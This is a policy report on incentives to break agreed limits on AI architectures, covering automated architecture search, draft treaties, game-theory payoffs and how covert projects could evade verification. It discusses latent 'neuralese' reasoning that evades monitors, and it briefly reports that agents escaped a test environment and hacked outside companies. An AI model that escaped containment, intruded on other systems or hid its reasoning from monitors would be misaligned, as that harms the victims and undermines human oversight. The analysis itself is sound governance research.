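# Competitive incentives to break agreed limits on AI architecture research

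## What would a limit on AI architectures forbid, and whom would it bind?

An architecture limit is an agreed rule that forbids AI developers to research, scale up or deploy certain model designs. Developers built most of today's methods for checking an AI system's safety around one family of designs, and people who propose limits worry that a different design could make those methods useless. No binding agreement exists, but several groups have drafted or sketched one. The matter has become more pressing since AI systems began to search for better designs themselves. Such a search may eventually find a design that is both more capable and forbidden, which would give companies, governments and independent programmers a reason to break the rule.

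### Architectures and the safety tools that depend on them

The architecture of an AI model is how its parts fit together and how information flows between them. The training method is the procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until it does well on examples. Both affect how the model behaves, and most proposed limits cover both.

Most large language models are transformers, an architecture introduced in 2017. A transformer handles text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it looks back over all the earlier ones, a step called attention, and passes the result up through a stack of layers to predict the next token. It then adds that token to the row and starts again from the first layer. The number of layers is fixed, so when a problem takes more steps than they allow, the model has to write down intermediate results. This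 written reasoning is called the model's chain of thought, and it is useful for safety because a person or a second AI model can read it for signs of cheating or more serious misbehavior.

A model with latent reasoning keeps its intermediate results as internal numbers, which flow back into the model without being turned into words. AI researchers also call this "neuralese". Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) warns that such designs could quickly make a model's reasoning much harder to monitor, as could systems in which several AI agents pass internal numbers to one another. A monitor could still watch what the system does, but this also becomes less reliable on its own, because a model that can plan out of sight can work out less conspicuous ways to misbehave.

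A new design can make existing safety tools ineffective even if the model remains readable. Developers today study a model before release and use the results to argue that it is safe to use. If the model kept learning from its users, it would soon differ from the one the developer had studied, and the results would no longer support that argument.

### How automated search finds a new design

In a transformer, the computation that attention requires grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the text quadruples the computation. Researchers have long looked for alternatives that need less. One family, linear attention, replaces the look back over every earlier token with a fixed-size memory that the model updates as it processes the text. Human experts usually need months to produce one competitive design, which makes the field an obvious target for automated AI research, in which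 AI systems propose, code, run and evaluate experiments on how to build better AI.

The best-known example is ASI-Arch, which Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, first presented under the title "AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery". Older search programs chose from a menu of parts that humans had drawn up. ASI-Arch has no menu. In each round a language model takes one of the ten best designs so far, looks at four others from the top fifty, consults notes on about 100 human papers, and writes the code for a new variant. Automatic checks throw out near-copies and faulty code. The system then trains the survivor at a tiny size, 20 million parameters on a billion tokens, and scores it against DeltaNet, an existing linear-attention design:

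fitness = ⅓ × [σ(improvement in prediction loss) + σ(improvement on benchmarks) + judge's mark]

The function σ maps each improvement to a fixed range, so no single measurement can dominate. The judge is another language model, which gives a mark between 0 and 1 for qualities such as simplicity, efficiency and novelty. Another agent writes up why the design did well or badly, and the next round starts from that analysis.

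ASI-Arch ran 1,773 such experiments, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues scaled about 150 of them up to 340 million parameters, where 105 set a new best result under the team's test conditions, and took five on to 1.3 billion. The project used about 20,000 GPU hours (GPUs are the chips that train AI models). The best of the five averaged 52.01% across 14 tests, against 51.04% for DeltaNet and 51.38% for Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison. Its gain over DeltaNet was nearly three times Mamba2's, as the abstract reports, but both gains were under one percentage point. One of the five finalists did worse than Mamba2, and the gain over DeltaNet shrank from 0.77 points on the tests that had guided the search to 0.29 on fresh ones. The rate of discovery probably matters more for an architecture limit. The number of record designs rose almost in a straight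 line with the number of experiments, so more computing power produced more designs.

A later system needed far fewer attempts. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) gave sixteen copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra different scientific backgrounds, from Bayesian filtering to dynamical systems, and a joint budget of 80 rounds. The team trained 63 designs at 150 million parameters. Its best design, found in round 68, adds a second, simpler memory to GDN2, a recent design, and updates that memory first. At 1.3 billion parameters, it beat GDN2 in every category of test, scoring 54.53% on common-sense questions, for example, against GDN2's 52.65%. Both studies show the full loop working without a human designer, but the gains are modest, the models are far smaller than commercial ones, and neither study shows that a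 search can find a successor to the transformer.

Liu and colleagues also reran their search with a narrower score that counted only text prediction. It produced a different architecture, which was much better on one prediction test but worse at common-sense questions and at finding facts in a long text. The score therefore affects which designs a search selects, and neither team's score has a term for readable reasoning, so an unreadable design that scored well would have won. Liu and colleagues already reject any design that takes more than 1.2 times as long to train per step as GDN2. A developer who wanted to comply with a limit could add a similar filter for readability, provided someone can measure readability without much computation.

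*ASI-Evolve* (2026) extends a similar loop beyond architecture to preparing training data and designing training algorithms, so a rule that covered only architecture would leave much of the search unrestricted.

It is harder to see what the leading companies do in-house. The software developer Simon Willison noted that Anthropic produces 80% of its code with its own coding tool and that OpenAI used a model to cut the cost of serving its products by 20%. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, reviewed the wider evidence in 2026. On one open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement, while two human researchers achieved 23% in a similar time. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028. It is disputed whether today's partial automation already speeds up progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive,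 Amodei (2026), wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. IFP found some support for this in Anthropic's own benchmarks but, as of August, none in those of the research group Epoch AI. None of these figures is specifically about architecture search.

### Where a rule can bite

A limit can apply at three stages of development: the search for new architectures, the scaling up of what the search finds, and the deployment of the finished model.

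A rule on search forbids experiments on a class of designs, however small the models. A developer could cheat by running the experiments in secret, or by running them openly and describing them as something else, such as work on efficiency. A rule on scaling up allows exploration but forbids training a promising design beyond some size. A developer could break this rule by hiding a large training run, or by declaring the run but lying about the model's design.

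The effect of a limit on deployment, meaning the use of a finished model, depends heavily on whether it covers use inside the company. A ban that covered only products on sale would let a developer keep a forbidden model for its own research, where automated AI research would make it most valuable. A developer could also sell access to a forbidden model through an ordinary chat window, since customers see the answers and not the architecture. Redwood Research therefore wants disclosure to cover every general-purpose model inside a company that is at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including prototypes. Redwood Research adds that dropping a poorly monitorable architecture costs a company less early in development. If a rule applies only at deployment, the developer has already paid for the training and has a working model.

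### What the existing proposals would forbid

The most detailed legal text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted.

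Compute thresholds alone would not restrict architecture search, which fits easily into the free zone. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so one of ASI-Arch's small experiments took about 10¹⁷ operations, and the largest runs by Liu and colleagues took just under 10²¹. The draft also lets people keep up to sixteen top-end AI chips outside monitored sites. If ASI-Arch's GPUs were of that class, sixteen of them could have done the entire project in about seven and a half weeks.

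Article VIII restricts improvements in the training of general-purpose AI that would significantly raise capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computing power needed. It also restricts training methods that evade the thresholds and work on better AI chips. Research on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal as long as it does not advance general abilities. An international office classifies restricted research as either controlled or banned. Each state monitors controlled research in its territory and opens it to the office. States may not conduct, fund, host, teach or publish banned research, and must stop everyone in their territory from conducting it. Scher and colleagues justify these restrictions with the history of the field. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by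 a factor of three each year. The transformer alone cut it by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress.

Article VIII defines forbidden research by its effect and doesn't name any architectures. This is hard to apply because a researcher often cannot know before an experiment whether the result will be dramatic. Under the draft, the office would answer questions about borderline work, and people who accidentally discover something restricted could report it through secure channels. That may suit a human laboratory with a few projects a year, but a search that tries hundreds of designs would produce borderline cases faster than an office could rule on them. For training runs between the two thresholds, Scher and colleagues suggest a simpler test in which inspectors check that the run uses only approved methods, for example from a whitelist. Under a whitelist, a newly found architecture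 is forbidden until someone adds it, even if no one has shown it to be dangerous.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, takes nearly the opposite approach in *AI 2040* (July 2026), better known as Plan A. The group offers this year-by-year scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both can inspect, and they raise a common ceiling on AI capabilities at the same pace (Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing Plan A*, 2026). The plan doesn't start with a list of forbidden designs. Everyone can see everyone's research, and governments ban what alarms them as it comes up.

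In the scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 with an architecture that learns on the job from small amounts of data. Chinese regulators think it is fine. American regulators and outside risk assessors want a ban, because safety arguments depend on studying a model before deployment. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who threaten and bargain until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that binds both sides. Under the general rule, a practice is forbidden once most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", agree that it is unsafe.

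The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is only half an agreement. Treaties normally limit in advance what is left to bargain over, as the World Trade Organization's dispute procedure does, and a government would hesitate to expose its economy to a rival without knowing how the two would settle disputes. One of the plan's creators replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose, that better procedures were welcome, and that even muddling through "on a case by case basis" would improve on the present. That may be right about safety, but the looseness creates a problem for compliance. The Chinese company in the story has broken no rule when it makes its discovery, and it has every reason to push ahead until the ban arrives.

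Redwood Research asks for less than either of these plans. It wants each company to publish a policy that explains which architectures it thinks could hide reasoning, what evidence would make such a design acceptable, and how it will trade performance against monitorability. It suggests assessing designs by opaque serial depth, a Google DeepMind measure of how long a chain of computation a model can carry out without passing through readable text. Each company would write its own rule and could change it, as long as it made the change public. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all say that they do not use neuralese architectures, according to Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice*, a post by a member of the evaluation group METR. These statements describe current practice and do not bind the companies.

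These plans also differ in which architectures they count as bad. Article VIII would outlaw a highly efficient design even if humans could read all of its reasoning, while Redwood Research's test would allow it. A party's temptation to cheat depends on which test applies, because a ban on highly efficient designs forbids what competitors want most.

### The calls for pacing since July 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and later more than 1,300, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI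 and Anthropic endorsed the letter. A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies.

The letter's central request is for the ability to slow down if necessary, and it does not single out any architecture. IFP rightly calls the word "pacing" vague. Amodei's September plan does not single out an architecture either. It has three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies, and then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to the evaluators and stressed that pacing does not mean halting technical progress.

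As of December 2026, no binding rule anywhere forbids research into an AI architecture, or its use, on the ground that safety tools cannot handle it. The closest existing control covers the deployment of particular models. US authorities use export controls to decide which American models are released to the general public, which go only to approved users and which are not released. *How the US and China Can Step Back* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes this arrangement as de facto licensing.

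### The parties, and what counts as defection

Companies are the most visible party because they train the largest models. A limit could bind them through national law, a contract with one another, or a public promise. States would sign a treaty and have to enforce it at home. They could also break it themselves, by running a secret government project or by knowingly letting a favored domestic company break it.

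Open-source developers, who publish models, code or methods for anyone to use, are the hardest group to cover. Many are academics or volunteers with no seat at a negotiation, and a treaty would reach them only through the law of the country where they work. For example, most of ASI-Arch's creators work at universities and research institutes in Shanghai, and they have released the search system and all 105 of its record designs. The number of people a limit must cover therefore depends greatly on whether it applies to searching for architectures or to scaling them up. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that the leading AI conferences have about 70,000 attendees. A rule on scaling up would mainly concern the company staff, while a rule on search would have to cover many of the conference attendees as well.

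Defection means breaking an agreed limit, openly or in secret, while others still keep it. A state or developer that never joined is an outsider and cannot defect, though it can undermine the agreement just as much. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer joint restraint to joint defection.

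## What does the first party to break the limit gain?

The companies are in a prisoner's dilemma only if each gains more by breaking a limit alone than by keeping it with the others, and it isn't obvious that this is so. A developer that adopts a forbidden design may pull ahead of its rivals, but it also has to pay for the switch and use a system that its safety tools can't handle. Fairly small changes in these gains and losses produce a different kind of game, in which an agreement can hold without penalties.

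### The payoffs in a two-party game

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rival countries that have agreed to pause research on more capable AI. Each decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to keep the pause or secretly carry on. Gan's game concerns a pause on all capability research, not a limit on architectures, but the choice has the same form. The payoffs to one of the two countries are:

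| | Rival keeps the agreement | Rival breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the agreement | C = 2.5 (joint restraint) | S = 0.6 (restraint while the rival advances) |
| Break it | T = 3.2 (unanswered defection) | R = 1.0 (open race) |

Each number is what the country can expect to have left after the risk of a catastrophe, minus what it spends:

C = (1 − p₀)(Y + χZ) − d

T = (1 − p₁)(Y + Z) − c

R = (1 − p₂)(Y + χZ) − c

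S = (1 − p₁)Y − d

Y is the value of surviving, whoever leads in AI, and Z is the extra value of the strategic control that comes with the lead. A country that breaks the limit while the other keeps it gets all of Z. If both keep it or both break it, each gets only a share of Z, χ. The probability of a catastrophe is p₀ if neither country advances, p₁ if one does and p₂ if both do, and a catastrophe destroys all of this value for both countries. Development costs c, and pausing costs a smaller amount, d.

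Gan sets Y at 1, Z at 4 and χ at one half. The three risks are 10%, 20% and 40%, and the costs are 0.8 and 0.2. This gives:

C = 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5

T = 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2

R = 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0

S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

If its rival keeps the pause, a country gains 0.7 by breaking it. If its rival breaks the pause, the country gets 0.6 by holding back and 1.0 by joining the race. Each country therefore does better by breaking the pause whatever its rival does, so both break it and get 1.0, when each could have had 2.5 if both had kept it. Most of the 1.5 each loses comes from the higher risk of catastrophe (0.9), and the rest is money spent on the race.

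These values are illustrative. Gan writes that no evidence guides the choice of Y and Z, so the example shows how the parts are related but doesn't measure any real government's temptation to break the limit.

The assumption that an unanswered defector gets all of the control is especially generous, and Gan's own simulation of AI progress gives a reason to doubt it. In one run, a country that starts six months behind cheats for an entire 36-month pause while the leader waits. It overtakes the leader, but the leader is still the first to develop AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. Once the cheating country is ahead, it has nobody left to copy, and its own research is only about 13% as fast as the leader's would be. In that run, cheating benefits the country only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the country can use it before either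 side develops such AI.

### When the dilemma becomes a different game

None of the following variations comes from Gan's paper. Each one changes a single input to Gan's formulas and leaves the others alone.

Suppose a better design wins the defector a share s of strategic control. T is then 0.8 × (1 + 4s) − 0.8, or 3.2s, and defection beats joint restraint only if s is above about 0.78. This threshold is well above the half share the party would have under the agreement, because defection doubles the risk to everything it has and adds 0.6 to its development costs.

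If s is lower than that, the outcome depends on who gets the rest of the control. If neither party does, for instance because outsiders gain it, S stays at 0.6 and the game becomes a stag hunt. Each party then does best to show restraint if it expects the other to do so, and to defect if it does not. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

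If the restrained party keeps the rest of the control instead, S rises to 0.6 + 3.2(1 − s), and holding back is better than joining a race for any s below 0.875. Between 0.78 and 0.875, each party wants to defect only if the other doesn't, which game theorists call chicken. Below 0.78, restraint is best whatever the rival does.

The risk of lone defection, p₁, matters just as much. If the defector gets full control, T is 5(1 − p₁) − 0.8, which falls below 2.5 once p₁ passes 34%. Racing is still better than waiting if the rival races, so this is also a stag hunt. It holds only for p₁ between 34% and 40%, because in Gan's formulas one defector can't be more dangerous than two, and the risk of a race, p₂, is 40%. If p₂ rises with p₁ so that the two stay equal, the stag hunt lasts until both reach 70%. Above that, a party does better to hold back even if its rival is openly racing.

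| Change to Gan's example | C | T | R | S | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Defector wins 70% of control, rival gets none | 2.5 | 2.24 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Stag hunt |
| Defector wins 80%, rival keeps 20% | 2.5 | 2.56 | 1.0 | 1.24 | Chicken |
| Defector wins 70%, rival keeps 30% | 2.5 | 2.24 | 1.0 | 1.56 | Restraint always pays |
| Lone defection carries a 37% risk | 2.5 | 2.35 | 1.0 | 0.43 | Stag hunt |
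| Restraint costs as much as development | 1.9 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.0 | Prisoner's dilemma |

The variation in risk is probably the most relevant to architectures, since the reason to forbid a design is that existing safety methods fail on it. A developer that believes this should put p₁ higher for a forbidden design than for ordinary research, and will be less tempted to break the limit. But each party acts on its own estimate. A company that is confident in its engineers may put the risk at 20% and see a prisoner's dilemma, while a more worried competitor puts it at 37% and sees a stag hunt. Whether the agreement holds then depends on the more confident company.

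The limit can also fail in a stag hunt. In the 37% example, a party gains only 0.15 by keeping the limit if its rival also keeps it, and loses 0.57 if its rival does not. It should therefore keep the limit only if it is at least 79% sure that its rival will too. In a prisoner's dilemma, a party does better by breaking the limit however sure it is of its rival, so the parties have to change the payoffs, through penalties or through monitoring good enough to make cheating unprofitable.

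The last row of the table reflects a difference between a pause and an architecture limit. Countries that pause save most of their development costs, and those savings contribute 0.6 to C, the value of cooperation, in Gan's example. Developers under an architecture limit save very little because they continue to train permitted models. If restraint costs as much as development, C drops to 1.9, and the gain from lone defection almost doubles, from 0.7 to 1.3. On the other hand, permitted models keep improving, so a defector gains a smaller lead over its rivals than it would if they had paused. That should lower s, although in this version a share of about 0.59 is enough to make defection worthwhile.

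The weaker party gains more by breaking the limit. If one party would hold 60% of the control under the agreement and the other 40%, the stronger gains 0.34 by defecting alone and the weaker gains 1.06. A limit that preserves the current order therefore requires the weaker party to give up more.

### RAND's racing model

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, built a simpler game for RAND, an American research organization. Two identical countries simultaneously make a single choice between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one, which gains speed by moving resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which RAND defines as AI that can replace human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. The country that develops AGI first receives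 a payoff of A, and the other receives B, which is also positive because that country can still adopt the technology.

The temptation to accelerate therefore depends on the difference between A and B, not just on the size of the prize. If, hypothetically, acceleration raised a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 70%, the country would gain a fifth of A − B. Acceleration would be worthwhile only if this gain exceeded the expected harm from the more dangerous AGI it would produce. An arrangement to share the benefits of AI would reduce the temptation by raising B.

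Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries will tend to accelerate when the advantage of coming first outweighs the risks they perceive. Both can then be stuck, because either would lose out by slowing down alone, even though both would benefit from slowing down together. If the perceived risks are larger, they may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable, much as in a stag hunt. Abraham and colleagues expect incentives to favor acceleration until countries can coordinate on the basis of common knowledge of the global risks, meaning that each side knows the risks and knows that the other does too.

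The model assumes that both countries have the same information and the same view of the risks, so it can't represent a government that races because it underestimates the danger or thinks its rival does. It also includes no agreement to break, so it describes the incentive to move fast but leaves out secret cheating.

### How large the advantage is in practice

None of these models contains a measured value for the advantage. Its size depends on how much computation a better design saves, how long rivals go without the design, whether it speeds up further research, and how much switching to it costs.

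AI researchers usually express an improvement as an efficiency multiplier. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* defines algorithmic progress as reaching the same capabilities with less computation, so a multiplier of two means reaching them with half the computation.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that the recent growth in capabilities has come mainly from algorithmic progress. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier in future without exceeding that figure in any single training run. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement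 learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers.

A developer with a better algorithm can reach the frontier without the largest training run, so less wealthy developers would also be tempted to break a limit, and it has to account for them. But a company with a lot of compute can test more designs and make more use of a good one, so it gains more from the same discovery.

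Architecture is only one part of algorithmic progress, and perhaps a small one. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models with different combinations of the two. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient, a gain of about 24% a year. The recipes include optimizers and training settings as well as architecture, so architecture alone contributed less than that.

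Those experiments used at most 10¹⁹ operations each, and small experiments can understate the value of a design. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with mixture-of-experts models, in which only some parts of the model work on each token. In the paper's example, which uses made-up numbers, the design is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary one at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A developer that breaks the limit can therefore find a promising design through an automated search at small scale, but can't learn how much it is worth without an expensive training run, which is also harder to hide.

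The temptation to break a limit is probably small most of the time and occasionally very large. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that most progress is incremental and that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart. A limit could survive years of small improvements and still fail when automated research finds the next idea of that importance.

An efficiency multiplier can also be expressed as a lead in time. If efficiency triples each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a rival that keeps to permitted methods needs about seven and a half months to make up for a design that halves the computation. Davidson mentions rumors of tenfold yearly gains inside the companies, which would reduce that time to less than four months. Faster progress across the field shortens any single advantage, provided that the permitted methods keep improving.

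A company that complies can still improve its models through work on data and reinforcement learning, unless the limit covers those too. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article on Kaplan's post, reproduces figures for three versions of Claude Sonnet released between June 2024 and February 2025. All three were equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but their scores on Anthropic's general index of capabilities rose from 130 to 140.5. Kaplan uses this as evidence of how much reinforcement learning can add. A limit that covers only architectures leaves these other methods available, which reduces the gain from breaking it.

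Even a small efficiency multiplier would be worth a lot of money. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If a forbidden design doubled the efficiency of all this spending, it would be worth close to another $10 billion of computing every quarter. The true figure would be lower, because part of the spending goes on things that a new architecture doesn't speed up. But even a 10% improvement across the board would be worth almost $1 billion a quarter.

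A company can't easily tell how far ahead it is. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its peers but has no access to their data. A developer in that position has to guess whether a forbidden design would put it in front or only help it catch up. All these gains also last only as long as the design stays exclusive, which depends on secrecy and on how quickly others can rediscover or copy it.

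### Whether an early lead grows

A better architecture could be worth far more than the computation it saves if it also speeds up the search for the next one. AI systems do much of the research at the leading companies. A developer that can run them with less computation can run more of them, and may find further improvements before its rivals have matched the first.

Davidson states the condition for this using a ratio, r, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. If r is above 1, each improvement makes the next one easier, even with a fixed stock of chips, and in Davidson's chart progress rises steeply within five to eight months of full automation. If r is below 1, ideas become harder to find faster than research speeds up, and the effect fades. In terms of Gan's game, a high r would push the defector's share of control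 toward 1, while a low r would leave it with a lead of little more than the original efficiency gain.

No one outside the companies can measure r well. Davidson argues that the usual estimates are somewhat too high, because companies have tested new algorithms on ever larger training runs, where scale-dependent designs look better. But Davidson thinks this bias is small, and asks companies to publish the data that would settle it.

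The evidence on how much AI already speeds up research is better. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on confidential information from inside the company. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, as AP (2026) reported, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could "accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders therefore can't check the estimate in detail, but the redactions suggest that Anthropic considers such knowledge valuable to its competitors.

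Tadepalli (2026) disputes the 80% figure in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. Researchers who become more productive have more ideas to test, so their employer has a strong incentive to buy more compute for experiments. Once Tadepalli counts this extra compute separately, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. The calculation uses a simple model in which progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labor includes the work of AI systems.

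The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much a better design would speed up research. If the design let a company run twice as many AI researchers with the same computing power for experiments, research would speed up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. If it also halved the computing power each experiment needed, research would go twice as fast. Either speedup would be a serious advantage over several years, but in a few months neither would obviously be enough to win more than three quarters of the control at stake.

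### What it costs to switch

A developer usually can't install a new architecture in an existing model. It has to train a new model, adapt the software that trains and runs its models, and repeat much of the later training that makes a model useful to customers. It also loses the safety tools it built for the old design, or pays to replace them. In Gan's example, lowering the defector's payoff by 0.7, about a sixth of the value Gan assigns to strategic control, would cancel the temptation to defect.

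How much the first party could lose is also uncertain, because most designs that look good in small tests, including those from the automated searches, have never been tested in a large training run. A company that uses such a design for its next main model may lose months if the advantage disappears at full scale.

These costs do less to deter a developer from breaking a limit on deployment, because by then it has already paid for training and knows whether the design works.

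### How people behave in an experimental race

Game theory assumes that parties work out their payoffs. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested what people actually do. They recruited participants online, paired them and told each one to act as a company in a technology race.

In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. A player who chose Unsafe also earned 1.4 points more in that round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player who had gone furthest by the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

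A player who won or tied then faced a risk of losing everything, proportional to the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. For a player who had chosen it every round, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players could see each other's past choices, progress and accumulated risk.

The analysis covers 338 participants from 172 pairs. Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and the data supported neither. People did not choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a separate test of their appetite for risk didn't predict their choices in the race. The researchers added the 10% group later.

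Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players responded to their rival. When a player had just chosen Safe and was level in the race, their odds of choosing Unsafe next were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe. Players who started with Unsafe also tended to choose it again later.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, those further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, but the result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The idea that falling behind encourages unsafe choices fits the arithmetic of Gan's game, in which the weaker party has more to gain from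 defecting, but it needs a new experiment designed to test it.

The payoffs help explain why people took risks even in the 90% group. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe receive 59 points each. A player who chooses Unsafe just once against such a rival finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize, with only a 10% risk of losing it, for an expected 99 points. Real AI companies don't usually lose everything because a competitor is slightly ahead, so the temptation was probably stronger in the experiment than it is for them.

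Several other differences limit what the results show about laboratories. A reckless player could hurt only themselves, while an AI catastrophe would also harm the competitor and everyone else. The players had no agreement to break and no way to cheat in secret. They were members of the public making a few quick decisions, whereas a company has boards, lawyers, investors and employees who may resign. Every pair faced the same competition, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have behaved without a rival. It does make it plausible that visible defection spreads, because people answered a rival's unsafe choice with one of their own even when the risk to themselves was high.

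Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the race in August with language models as the players. This has some practical relevance because AI systems now make many of the smaller decisions in AI research. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33%, and three Gemini models 73% to 83%. The human rate was 56%. The models had no common strategy. Claude Sonnet 5 reacted mainly to its opponent's last move, as people did, while the assigned level of risk best predicted the choices of two of the Gemini models.

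A model may make few unsafe choices without understanding the danger. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on a different, much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time, though stronger models may do better.

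The wording of the instructions also affected whether leaders or last-place players chose Unsafe more often. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When its instructions described the company's executive as someone who liked risk, it chose Unsafe 50% of the time when it was last and 63% when it was leading.

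## Could a better architecture found by automated research stay secret?

Secrecy weakens an architecture limit in two ways. It makes a forbidden discovery worth having, because a design that every rival can copy gives its finder little advantage. It also prevents rivals from knowing whether a developer is keeping the limit. In the stag-hunt version of Gan's game, a party should keep the limit only if it is at least 79% sure that its rival will, and companies can hardly be that sure about research they cannot see.

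Automated research makes secrets easier to keep. Members of a human research team have to know what they are working on, and any of them may talk or leave. If AI systems propose and run the experiments, a handful of people can direct a forbidden project. The engineers who look after the chips need to know that a large job is running, but not what design it tests. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, adds that AI systems are easy to copy and considerably harder to detect than human researchers. Scher, also the lead author of the draft treaty, lists whistleblowers first among the ways to find covert projects, and a project with few people has few potential whistleblowers.

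Automation also makes a secret architecture easier to rediscover, because a rival with similar AI models, the same published papers and enough chips can run much the same search. Inspectors may eventually see more of an automated laboratory than of a human one since, as Scher points out, closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and ethical objections than closely monitoring people.

### How small a secret project could be

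The best evidence on the size of a project is *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also published the draft treaty. The paper covers 36 innovations that Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek used in the first stage of training two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the computation in all the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it and noted how fast the hardware was.

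About half of the innovations needed less hardware than eight H100s, Nvidia chips that AI companies use for training. A cap on total computation at the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model, would also have ruled out only about half. The draft treaty would let people keep twice that many chips outside monitored sites. Scher calls a cluster of eight "effectively undetectable" because no known method could reliably find every cluster of that size worldwide.

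Eight of the 36 innovations are changes to the architecture. The table gives Barnett's estimate of the computation used to develop each, and the time eight H100s would need to do it at their full theoretical speed, which real training runs don't reach.

| Innovation | Year | What it changed | Operations | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
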